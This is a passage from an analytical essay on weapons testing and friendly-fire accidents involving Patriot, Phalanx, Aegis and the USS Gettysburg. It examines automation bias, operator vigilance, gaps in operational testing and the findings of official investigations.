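| Patriot, Dhahran, 1991 | Unclear, but the system had no target to engage | Over 100 hours of running, fast target, partly updated software | Israeli recordings after 8 hours |
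| Phalanx, El Paso, 1989 | Unclear | Another ship close to the line of fire | Unclear |
| Phalanx, Jarrett, 1991 | Automatic | Chaff from another ship | None known |
| Phalanx, Yuugiri, 1996 | Unclear, though an officer ordered the crew to fire | Towing aircraft within the gun's reach | Same kind of accident in Taiwan in 1994 |
| Oerlikon, Lohatlha, 2007 | Manual | Sheared pin, gun just repaired | Pin failure abroad; disputed trials in the 1990s |

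Planners could have listed most of the surroundings in advance, because warships sail in groups and carry chaff, and towed targets are pulled by another craft. Planners more easily forget variables that describe the weapon itself, such as the hours since its last restart, its software version and the wear on its parts.

Testers can cover many combinations of the listed variables in a few runs. With ten variables of two settings each, six well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings, and twelve can include every set of three. The clock error at Dhahran needed a long period of continuous operation, a fast target and a particular version of the software, and it appeared every time those conditions coincided. Twelve runs would therefore have caught it if all three had been on the list. A single run would probably miss a failure that happens on only one pass in 20.

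A test of the Jarrett's gun in automatic mode against another ship's chaff could have revealed the mistake. The Missouri's position behind the cloud affected the damage but probably not whether the gun fired, so the test probably would not have needed to recreate the whole incident.

Lohatlha is the case that a careful test plan would most likely have missed. The accident combined a hidden broken pin, a gun that had just come back into action and a line of crews within its reach. Few planners would deliberately break that pin in a test unless they had heard of the failure abroad. More testing would have added little in the case of the Yuugiri, because everyone knew that a plane was towing the target and the crew was supposed to confirm where it was.

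When tests leave gaps, commanders can use the weapon only under the conditions that were tested. At Dhahran, they could have done this by restarting the computer every 8 hours to reset its clock. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds, so a battery would have been out of action for about 0.3 per cent of the time. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and seaports, and they could have taken turns restarting.

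Such a rule would have been riskier for the Jarrett. Its crew could have kept Phalanx out of automatic mode whenever the Missouri was close, but Iraq had fired a real anti-ship missile at the group that day.

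## Whether operators catch the machine's errors

The operator is the last safeguard against faults that testers miss or that nobody corrects. Before the 2003 war, the Army relied on Patriot's crews to notice the software's known classification errors, without testing whether they could.

### Why supervisors miss rare errors

Under supervisory control, an operator has little to do for long periods and then must act within seconds. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant. Hawley recalled that Vane described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

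People quickly lose vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In a simulated drone mission described in *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), operators became worse at detecting threat warnings within about half an hour.

According to the research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people monitor automation less carefully when it seldom fails, and this is true of both experts and novices. In one experiment, people found more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

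Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, such as a recommendation to fire at a friendly jet. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an operator in automatic mode might let a mistaken launch go ahead because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

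Even an alert operator has good reason to defer to a machine that is nearly always right. Suppose an operator notices that a supposed missile is flying along a landing route. Assume that this happens in 90 per cent of cases in which the software has mistaken a jet for a missile, and by coincidence in 5 per cent of cases in which the missile is real. If e is the share of all launch recommendations that are mistaken, the chance that this one is mistaken is

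0.9e / (0.9e + 0.05(1 − e))

If the software's error rate, e, is 1 in 1,000, a target that the operator doubts has a less than 2 per cent chance of being a friendly jet. An operator who always held fire when in doubt would spare about 55 real missiles for every friendly jet. If e is 2 in 11, as it was in American Patriot engagements in 2003, the chance is 80 per cent. Operators therefore need to know roughly how often the software is wrong before they can decide what to do when they doubt it.

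### Two experiments

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students supervise simulated air traffic in three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the students decided which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the software found and resolved these conflicts. The software failed on six of the 30 conflicts in both groups, and the students had to notice and step in.

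Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the software had missed, but the share they caught was not significantly different. In air defence, catching an error late can matter as much as missing it. Even on the longest estimate, the crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to decide.

The students also caught fewer failures when they felt busier or more tired than usual. For each extra point on a ten-point workload scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to catch the next failure. A test with a rested crew and a light workload may therefore overstate how many failures operators will catch. The findings on trust were less clear. Students caught more failures when they trusted the software more than usual, but in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, rising trust had slowed participants down.

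*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied a task closer to air defence. In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

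In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, and members of the public did so 18.2 per cent of the time. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment could not prove this.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, but this figure may overstate their distrust. The analysis covers 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 easy trials with AI advice that the cadets should have had. It therefore seems to include trials in which the advice matched a cadet's first answer, so the cadet had no reason to change it.

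The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still undergoing testing. This difference is sensible if the tests covered the cadets' task. But a crew that hears only that its weapon passed its tests may rely on it to identify friendly aircraft, even if the tests included no friendly aircraft.

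Both experiments were easier than war in one respect, because errors were common enough for participants to expect them. But they may exaggerate the problem, since the participants had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. Three of the nine gave experts their usual kind of work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found none also used experts on familiar tasks. Neither experiment can therefore provide an error rate for Patriot crews, which would have to come from tests with those crews.

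### How Patriot crews came to trust the system

Vane asked Hawley's team how the Army had reached a point where the shootdowns of 2003 were almost inevitable. The team read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed people and watched crews at work. Hawley traced the problem to Patriot's design. Engineers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, with little study of what those tasks were or whether people could do them.

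Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War then made the Army overconfident, although Hawley had heard anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft when Patriot was in automatic mode. He described a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army let crews go on believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. In terms of the formula above, the crews thought e was close to zero.

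Training did little to correct this. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army judged them by whether they carried out the steps properly, so a crew could pass without having to question a label on the screen. The Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts in the battery's control van and at battalion headquarters. Hawley wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it takes several years of full-time work to become competent at such a job. The Army's personnel system usually moved people on before then.

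Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown shows that an operator who misunderstands the system may fire it without meaning to. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire. When the false missile track appeared on 2 April, the officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

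Hawley's account conflicts with the AI Incident Database's, in which an operator fired the missiles, but Hawley's is probably more reliable because his team had read the inquiry documents. The Army's inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer, who had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight.

An exercise with a false track might have exposed the danger of the standby arrangement, but commanders had introduced that arrangement only days earlier, during a war. The Army later replaced it with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's consent for each engagement.

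The assumption that operators would make up for classification errors was much older, and testers had years to check it. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly jet in 1,000 for a missile. If crews catch nine out of ten of these errors, the combined failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If they catch none, because they believe what the software displays, it stays at 1 in 1,000. Testers could have measured this by inserting wrong labels into a simulated air battle and counting how many the crews caught. The wrong labels would have had to be rare, because a crew that sees them every few minutes soon starts looking for them.

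### Hollow tests

A test of whether operators catch the machine's errors is useful only if the testers know how well the crew was trained. Suppose an experienced crew catches 15 of 20 wrong labels with the old software, and a hastily trained crew catches 10 of 20 with the new version. The new version's displays may be worse, or the second crew may simply be less skilled. More elaborate statistics cannot separate the two explanations, because the software and the crew changed together.

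Hawley uses GAO's term "hollow test" for an extreme case, a test that meets the requirement to hold one but from which nobody learns anything about the system. When a crew is not ready, planners may script events to avoid whatever it cannot handle. The test then runs more smoothly, but it leaves out the difficult situations in which a crew would have to catch an error. Hawley saw much of this scripting in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. In a 1990 review of operational tests, he and a colleague found that poor preparation was among the most common reasons tests failed to answer the questions they were designed to answer.

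His remedy is to check before the test that crews have reached the required standard. But operational tests are supposed to use ordinary crews, and if ordinary units never reach the test crew's standard, the result will overstate how well the system would perform in war. Testing one well-prepared crew and one typical crew on the same software would show what the system can do and what it is likely to do in practice.

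Army testers relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews to assess how soldiers affected Patriot's performance. These are useful for finding out whether a switch is hard to reach or a symbol hard to read. But in Hawley's words, operators new to a system's functions often "don't know what they don't know". A soldier who believes Patriot never mistakes a jet for a missile may honestly report that its classifications are clear and helpful. Testers would learn more by freezing the screen, asking the soldier what each track is, and comparing the answers with the truth.

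Some of the crew problems of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier tests. According to Hawley, the Army usually dismissed them as isolated training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed. He made this judgement after the shootdowns, when the pattern was easier to see. His team also reviewed 20 years of reports in which specialists from his own profession assessed how well Patriot suited its soldiers. The team found no discussion of whether crews could still supervise the system effectively, and no mention of the shootdown of an Iranian airliner, the best-known air defence accident of the period.

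### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong conclusion

In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested that an attack might come that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark.

According to Kahn and colleagues (2024), Aegis was not in automatic mode and correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew reported a military aircraft descending and fired because they thought they were under attack.

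The reason for the crew's error is less clear. The 2024 report says they did not seem to recognise the information, while Kahn and colleagues (2026) say they rejected it, and cite the case as an example of distrust in automation. If the crew distrusted Aegis, they needed better evidence of when to rely on it, but if they never took in what it displayed, they needed clearer displays or practice at reading them under stress.

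A test of the equipment alone would not have revealed the problem, because Aegis would have produced the right data for an airliner climbing past the ship. Testers would have needed a crew that was busy with a simulated battle at sea and had received a warning of an air attack. They would also have had to record what the crew believed about the aircraft's height, because Aegis's own track would have shown no error.

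### Flight PS752: a misaligned radar

In January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) traces the mistake to the unit's move to a new position, after which someone failed to align the system properly with north. Every direction on the operator's screen was then wrong by 107 degrees. (Iran's final report, in 2021, put the error at 105 degrees.) The airliner was to the south-east of the unit, at a bearing of 143 degrees, but the operator saw it at

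143 + 107 = 250 degrees

It therefore looked like a target approaching Tehran from roughly the south-west.

The operator reported the target 25 seconds after detecting it, but the message did not get through to the coordination centre. He classified the aircraft as a threat and fired 20 seconds after the report. The unit's rules barred him from firing without an order if he could not reach the centre. The track continued after the first missile exploded, so he fired a second one 30 seconds after the first. These times are accurate to within about three seconds.

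The aircraft was behaving normally, and its transponder was working. The coordination centre had approved the flight about 15 minutes before the aircraft received permission to take off. The air defence network therefore had the information needed to recognise the airliner, but the operator did not connect this information with the target on his screen.

Iran was investigating its own forces, and *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, by Canada's Forensic Examination and Assessment Team (2021), called Iran's explanation incomplete. Military experts told the team that the unit's immediate commanders would have been responsible for overseeing the operator. According to CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned*, the team found no evidence of premeditation but blamed failures of command and control. Iran had blocked Canadian and Ukrainian investigators from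 doing a full analysis at the site, so the team relied partly on intelligence and on Iran's own report. The commanders' part is therefore not as well documented as the alignment error and the operator's decision.

A test with a correctly aligned radar would not have predicted this accident. Testers could misalign the radar without telling the crew, cut the link to headquarters and fly an aircraft past the unit along an airliner's route. They would learn whether the crew notices the error and whether it holds fire when it has no order to shoot. A crew has a fair chance of noticing, because a misaligned radar puts every aircraft in the wrong place. Comparing one airliner's position on the radar with its known route would reveal an error of 107 degrees.

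### Whether human control prevents these failures

The Army and the Navy have used similar automation in different ways. The table draws mainly on Kahn and colleagues' 2024 report.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system identify tracks automatically? | Yes | Yes |
| Can it fire unless a person stops it? | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes, under a setting called Auto-Special |
| Usual practice | Army guidance of 2002 made automatic the default | The Navy prefers people to decide |
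| Who judges a track? | A small crew in a van, with battalion headquarters | Several qualified officers and sailors, even when automatic functions are on |
| What training emphasised | Fast drills and trust in the system | The possibility of equipment failure, and the crew's own responsibility |

The two systems offer much the same functions, so the report attributes the difference in how crews relied on them to each service's rules and training. The evidence is better for the Army, whose guidance dates from the year before the Patriot shootdowns. One of the main Navy documents is a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident, so it may partly reflect what the Navy learned from that accident.

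The manual also shows how people can repeat a machine's mistake. It warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to gather more information about an aircraft that did not reply correctly, but to assume it was an enemy if there was no time to do so. A crew following this rule could have fired at the Tornado for much the same reason as the Patriot crew, whose software counted the missing reply as a sign of a missile.

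Human control does not prevent every wrong engagement. People ordered or fired the shots at Flight 655, at PS752 and at the bomber that the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri hit in 1996. Since Kahn and colleagues published their report, another Aegis ship, USS Gettysburg, has shot down a Navy jet. An operator who accepts the machine's label without checking it adds little protection. As Hawley put it, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

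These cases do not show that the weapons would be safer without people. Aegis gave the Vincennes correct data, and a system that applied suitable automatic criteria to those data might have spared the airliner. But in the PS752 shootdown, software would have received the same wrong direction for the aircraft as the operator did, and could have made the same mistake.

A list of accidents also leaves out the times someone stopped a mistaken launch, because these rarely become public. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again in that war, but according to Hawley there were no more ballistic missiles to engage. The war therefore provided no evidence of how many mistakes the stricter rule would have prevented, or how many real missiles it would have let through.

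## Connected systems and new software: the USS Gettysburg shootdown

An operator who doubts the display needs other information to check it against, and on a modern warship much of that comes from other ships and aircraft. In December 2024, several of these sources failed together aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg. The ship fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one. People ordered the shots, but they relied on an Aegis upgrade and network that the Navy had not finished testing.

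### How a friendly label gets lost

Besides its own SPY-1 radar, an Aegis ship can use IFF replies and Link 16, over which a jet broadcasts its position and identity. IFF now uses Mode 5, the encrypted mode that replaced Mode 4. The ship also has Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC). According to the CEC entry in DOT&E's fiscal 2023 report, ships and aircraft within line of sight exchange their radar and IFF measurements, and a processor combines these into a single track.

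The software then has to attach each reply to the right track. Suppose a jet flies at 250 metres per second and its IFF reply reaches the merging software four seconds late. By then the track has moved on by

250 × 4 = 1,000 metres

If the software accepts only replies within 500 metres of a track, it rejects this one, and the jet appears as unknown. Testers who examine the IFF equipment and the tracking separately will find that the reply was decoded correctly and the track is accurate. They will see the fault only if they run both together and check whether the label reached the track. Widening the limit to 2,000 metres would solve this problem, but the software might then attach the jet's reply to an enemy missile flying a kilometre behind it.

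The Navy has known about such problems since the 1990s. The U.S. Naval Institute (2001) reported that ships ran dissimilar programs for identifying and managing tracks because the Navy had upgraded different classes at different times. In a 1998 guidance document, the Navy called the result a "net degradation of warfighting capability", and sailors coped partly by shouting warnings to one another. Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (1998) reports that the computers on the first two cruisers with CEC did not work together properly. The Navy kept both ships from deploying.

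In 2002 DOT&E judged the shipboard version of CEC effective and suitable for combat, despite problems in how it worked with the ship's combat system. DOT&E noted that the CEC programme manager could not solve some of these problems alone, because they required changes to the combat systems connected to CEC.

### The night of 22 December

Gettysburg commanded air defence for the group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the group launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni force that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the investigation the Navy released in December 2025.

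Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain. His ship had taken no part in planning the strikes. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the finding that members of the watch team did not understand the timing of the strikes or the plan for the jets' return.

Several problems coincided as the jets came back:

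- The watch was changing in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship.
- A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, and the crew had reduced the SPY-1 radar's coverage for it until shortly before the shots.
- The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar plane overhead, had a radar fault.
- The ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, and the sailors on duty did not know.

Link 16 had also failed from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. GMT, according to Air Force Times (2025). It had been working again for more than two hours when the ship fired, but the investigation still listed a problem with the Link 16 messages in which aircraft report their position and identity, so the crew could not rely on them to mark the jets as friendly.

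The crew thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s approaching the carrier appeared as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT (early on 22 December local time in the Red Sea), Gettysburg fired one missile at each. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second jet accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

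The public accounts describe the captain as deciding to engage, but they do not name the Aegis control mode. Investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also found that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is a form of automation bias.

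At 11:25, elsewhere in the strike group, the group's legal officer noticed the correct label, "blue tracks", which marks friendly aircraft, on what others had identified as a missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. A faster order would probably have come too late for the first jet, but it could have protected the third if Gettysburg had gone on to fire at it.

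### What the Navy knew before the shots

The strike group had left the United States in September. Early in the deployment, the Navy found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system, including its identification and mutual tracking functions, according to Business Insider.

After the shootdown, sailors told investigators about several recurring IFF faults they had seen before it. Old replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies failed to appear, and some replies did not match CEC's tracks. It is uncertain how often these faults happened. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives an average of 11 breakdowns a day for the ship's identification systems, but takes the figure from an unnamed account.

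It is also unclear whether CEC was working that night. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary written before the investigation's release, claimed that CEC was down and that a working CEC would have prevented the mistake. But some replies failed to match CEC's tracks, which can happen only while CEC is producing tracks, so it must have worked for at least part of the deployment. The mismatch also means that switching CEC on would not have guaranteed a correct label.

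The ships had little practice together. The Navy had planned ten days of group training at sea, then cut this to two because it had too few refuelling ships on the East Coast. In the 45 days before the shootdown, Gettysburg spent seven with the group. "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration," one member of the group's staff told investigators. The training would also have tested this combination of ships, aircraft and software versions. Eight more days of jets returning to the carrier might have revealed that their labels sometimes went missing, if sailors had recorded it when it happened.

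These facts were nearly enough to predict the circumstances of the failure, because they indicated that one ship might not recognise returning jets during this deployment. But the crew had not properly reported the faults to their superiors, and nobody considered the faults together with the missed training. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. Such an assessment would have needed no new tests. Commanders could have required a voice check with the carrier before any shot near its landing pattern, though this would have somewhat delayed the response to real missiles.

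### What DOT&E had published

A test report is relevant only if it covers the software that Gettysburg carried. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, in the fiscal 2023 report, gives most of the information needed to check this. In August and September 2023, Navy testers ran an operational test on Gettysburg itself with Aegis Baseline 9.2.1, part of a larger upgrade called Advanced Capability Build 16 (ACB 16).

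The ship may have received changes in the 15 months that followed. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) reported that the Navy had already sent software updates to destroyers in the Red Sea. But USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class, still had Baseline 9.2.1 in March 2025. Gettysburg therefore probably had it too, perhaps with patches.

DOT&E uses the same titles every year for its entries on the two systems. The table also draws on DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* entries for fiscal 2024 and 2025 and its *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* entry for fiscal 2024.

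| Published | Report | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Fiscal 2023 | Too little data to judge ACB 16, or CEC with ACB 16. Unreliable hardware and unstable software in the Aegis displays and SPY-1 radar |
| *22 December 2024* | *Shootdown* | |
| Early 2025 | Fiscal 2024 | Still too little data. No test of CEC on Aegis ships that year. Same display and radar problems |
| March 2025 | Classified early fielding report on Baseline 9.2.3 | Not suitable for combat because of low reliability and availability, according to a summary published in 2026 |
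| March 2026 | Fiscal 2025 | Still too little data on the ACB 16 versions as a group. Performance problems in Aegis and CEC during the test on Chosin |

Only the first of these reports was public before the shootdown. The second covers the year to 30 September 2024, so the Navy would have known the state of its own tests by then.

The display and radar problems have little known connection with the shootdown, although they look like a warning. The crew had reduced the radar's coverage for the helicopter, and no published account of the investigation attributes the shootdown to a display fault.

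The findings on CEC are more relevant. The Navy began testing CEC with ACB 16 in July 2023, but the test was inadequate because problems with the supply of SM-6 missiles and the reliability of E-2D planes prevented several planned events. DOT&E expected the Navy to complete those events in fiscal 2024, about when the strike group deployed, but the Navy postponed completion to fiscal 2026.

"Insufficient data" means that nobody had shown the combination to work, which would justify extra caution but does not predict a failure or identify what might go wrong. An older DOT&E report was more specific about Baseline 9A, an earlier version of Aegis. When the Navy tested it with CEC in 2015, the results were below the goals for identification accuracy, track continuity and interoperability. A year later, DOT&E wrote that some CEC messages were not consistently reaching all units in the network.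 These reports predicted the type of failure, though the Navy may have corrected those faults before 2024.

### Would the missing tests have exposed the faults?

The 2023 test on Gettysburg included simulated engagements of crewed aircraft, but the aircraft served as targets. If they were playing the enemy, as is usual in such tests, a missing friendly label would not have counted as an error. To catch this error, testers would also have needed to fly some of the aircraft as friendly jets returning to a carrier and record whether each reply reached the right track.

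With that change, even a small test could have worked. Suppose the label went missing on one friendly pass in 20. The chance of seeing this at least once in 50 independent passes would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

With only 10 passes it would be 40 per cent, so cancelled events matter a great deal for faults that come and go.

Tests of connected systems are especially easy to disrupt because they need several units working at once. If each of five ships and aircraft is ready 90 per cent of the time, all five are ready only 59 per cent of the time. In December 2023 a supporting unit broke down before a test of CEC on the Navy's Zumwalt-class destroyers, so the testers could not evaluate how the network distributes data, one of their main aims.

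Testers can also include breakdowns in the test. Unreliable E-2D planes spoiled some of the CEC events in 2023, and an E-2D had a radar fault on the night of the shootdown. Once testers have collected data with everything working, they could repeat a few passes with the E-2D's radar off and Link 16 interrupted to see whether the crew notices what it has lost.

In 2018 the Navy set out plans for a broader test of how a carrier's own combat system works with the rest of a strike group, but at least five years later DOT&E reported that the test had still not taken place. DOT&E also reported that in an earlier attempt to evaluate a whole strike group with CEC, the operators were not proficient enough with CEC to support a complete evaluation.

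Even a complete test might have left out the circumstances of that night. Planners would have had to think of a helicopter landing and a change of watch just as the jets returned. Sailors who have served in a strike group know that such overlaps are common. GAO recommended that the Navy always include representatives of its operating forces when planning ship tests, but the Navy did not agree.

The best evidence of what the tests would have found comes from Chosin. In March 2025, three months after the shootdown, it tracked targets while linked by CEC to the destroyer USS Mustin. The exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and CEC, even though trouble with the ship's hull, machinery and electrical systems cut the test short. Chosin had the same version of Aegis that testers had tried on Gettysburg, so a similar two-ship test before the deployment would probably have found problems.

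I am less sure that it would have found the IFF fault. DOT&E did not publish what the problems on Chosin were, and the testers may have looked harder because they knew about the shootdown. Still, my best reading of the evidence is that a test could have checked for the missing friendly labels.

 The fault existed on many ships and recurred on Gettysburg, so a modest number of friendly passes had a fair chance of revealing it.

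### Training or software

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary of the investigation, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blamed too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means sailors speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake. The summary did not mention software.

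That same day, a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown fixing deficiencies in Aegis. Another said the interoperability fault involving IFF was "across the board" and not just on cruisers, The War Zone reported. The Navy had also started 15 training initiatives.

There is a good argument for the emphasis on training. More than 30 Navy warships had fought in the region, and many presumably had the same fault, but only Gettysburg is reported to have shot down a friendly jet. Its crew had also spent unusually little time with the carrier. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

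But a fault that every ship shares can still be a cause. Suppose the software loses the friendly label on one returning jet in 1,000. A well-practised crew fails to notice one lost label in 100, and a crew that has rarely worked with the carrier fails to notice one in 10. The risks for each returning jet are then

well-practised crew: 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

less practised crew: 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000

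The difference in risk between the two ships is due entirely to training. But a software fix that made lost labels ten times rarer would reduce the second ship's risk to 1 in 100,000, the same as better training would. Doing both would reduce it to 1 in a million.

A software fix reaches every crew that installs it and remains in place when sailors change jobs, but training helps against faults that nobody has found yet. The $55 million covers Aegis deficiencies in general, so it does not measure how much software contributed to this shootdown. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that both the ship's equipment and its crew's training had been deficient.

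Each fix also makes earlier test results less relevant. In its fiscal 2023 report, DOT&E listed four versions of ACB 16 and expected testing to end by December 2024. Two years later, it listed six versions and expected testing to end in fiscal 2027. Four versions allow 6 pairings of different versions in a network, and six allow 15, not counting carriers or radar planes.

The Navy cannot send ships to sea to test every pair after every update, but it can run some of these tests on land. A briefing from CNA, a research centre that works for the Navy, describes a hardware-in-the-loop test bed that connects combat systems at several sites and feeds them the same scripted air battle. The data links are also simulated, so they fail only when the script includes a failure. Engineers could add recordings of the late and missing IFF replies from Gettysburg's deployment, then check whether each new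 version still identifies the returning jets as friendly.

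## What later Patriot tests showed about the lessons of 2003

The Navy's repairs to Aegis are too recent to judge from public results. Patriot has a longer record, because the Army has put at least four new versions of its software through operational tests since 2003. These tests help show whether investigators were right to blame that year's shootdowns on software that misclassified aircraft, unreliable IFF, poor sharing of tracks, and crews who trusted the system too much. Later tests should have shown the same failures if the investigators were right and the Army had not removed the causes, but few such failures if the shootdowns were mostly bad luck.

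In its fiscal 2004 entry on the system, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, DOT&E wrote that the PAC-3's operational test and the war had both revealed significant problems, but that it still had too little data from Iraq for a full evaluation. It said that testers needed more simulators to study several batteries at once, and that the system needed to be tested during joint exercises with many types of aircraft.

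### Build 6: the first test of the repairs

The Army developed Post-Deployment Build 6 to correct many of the faults found in 2003. Its operational test ran from August to November 2006, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2006 entry. Soldiers faced simulated attacks at Fort Bliss in Texas, and testers in Colorado checked how Patriot worked with other air defence systems. The test also included a period of sustained operations and three flights with live missiles.

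The Army also used the test to try a new command arrangement. A Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, similar to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, was to take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van. It first had to show that it gave a better picture of the sky and could make decisions fast enough.

Hawley, whose team assessed the soldiers' side of the test, had expected trouble. In the year before, his team had seen the unit complete its training events without reaching the required performance. He wrote that fratricides like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent" in the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections.

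The 2003 diagnosis predicted this. But Hawley did not count the mistakes or the friendly flights that passed safely, and he had helped make the diagnosis he was now confirming. The simulators also did not model IFF, so simulated friendly aircraft may have been harder to recognise than real ones.

DOT&E's public account of the test, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, does not mention fratricide or the new command centre. (DOT&E used much the same title from fiscal 2006 to 2009. MEADS was a planned successor to Patriot that the Pentagon later dropped.) The account describes Patriot's performance against aircraft and cruise missiles as mixed but does not explain what went wrong. It supports Hawley on training, because DOT&E found that some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

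The same account contains the best public evidence that a repair worked. Patriot exchanged information with other forces' systems much better than in a similar demonstration in 2002, although some problems remained. However, testers had only one simulator, so they could not check how headquarters combined tracks from several batteries.

The Army had also improved the software that classifies targets. It planned to verify the improvement with a flight test in December 2007, but both targets failed. DOT&E's fiscal 2008 entry describes two targets imitating anti-radiation missiles that failed shortly after launch, probably in the same test. Patriot had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the classification software was the fix most closely tied to that shootdown.

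Even a successful intercept would not have shown whether Patriot still mistook descending jets for such missiles. None of DOT&E's public entries for builds 6 to 8 describes a trial that would have shown this.

### Build 6.5: engagements that should not have happened

The next version, build 6.5, had its developmental test in November and December 2008, at White Sands and at an Army software centre in Alabama. It met most of its objectives. But DOT&E's fiscal 2009 entry reports incidents in the ground tests in which Patriot misclassified targets, engaged targets it should have left alone, failed to engage others, or fired too many interceptors.

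This is the clearest public confirmation of the 2003 diagnosis from an office that had no part in developing the software. DOT&E did not say how often the mistakes happened or whether any of the wrongly engaged targets represented friendly aircraft. Some may have been missiles that would have landed harmlessly.

The tests produced no data on the new Mode 5 IFF. The Federal Aviation Administration was worried because the equipment could also transmit in Mode S, which civil aviation uses. Disabling that function resolved the safety concern, but too late for this round of testing.

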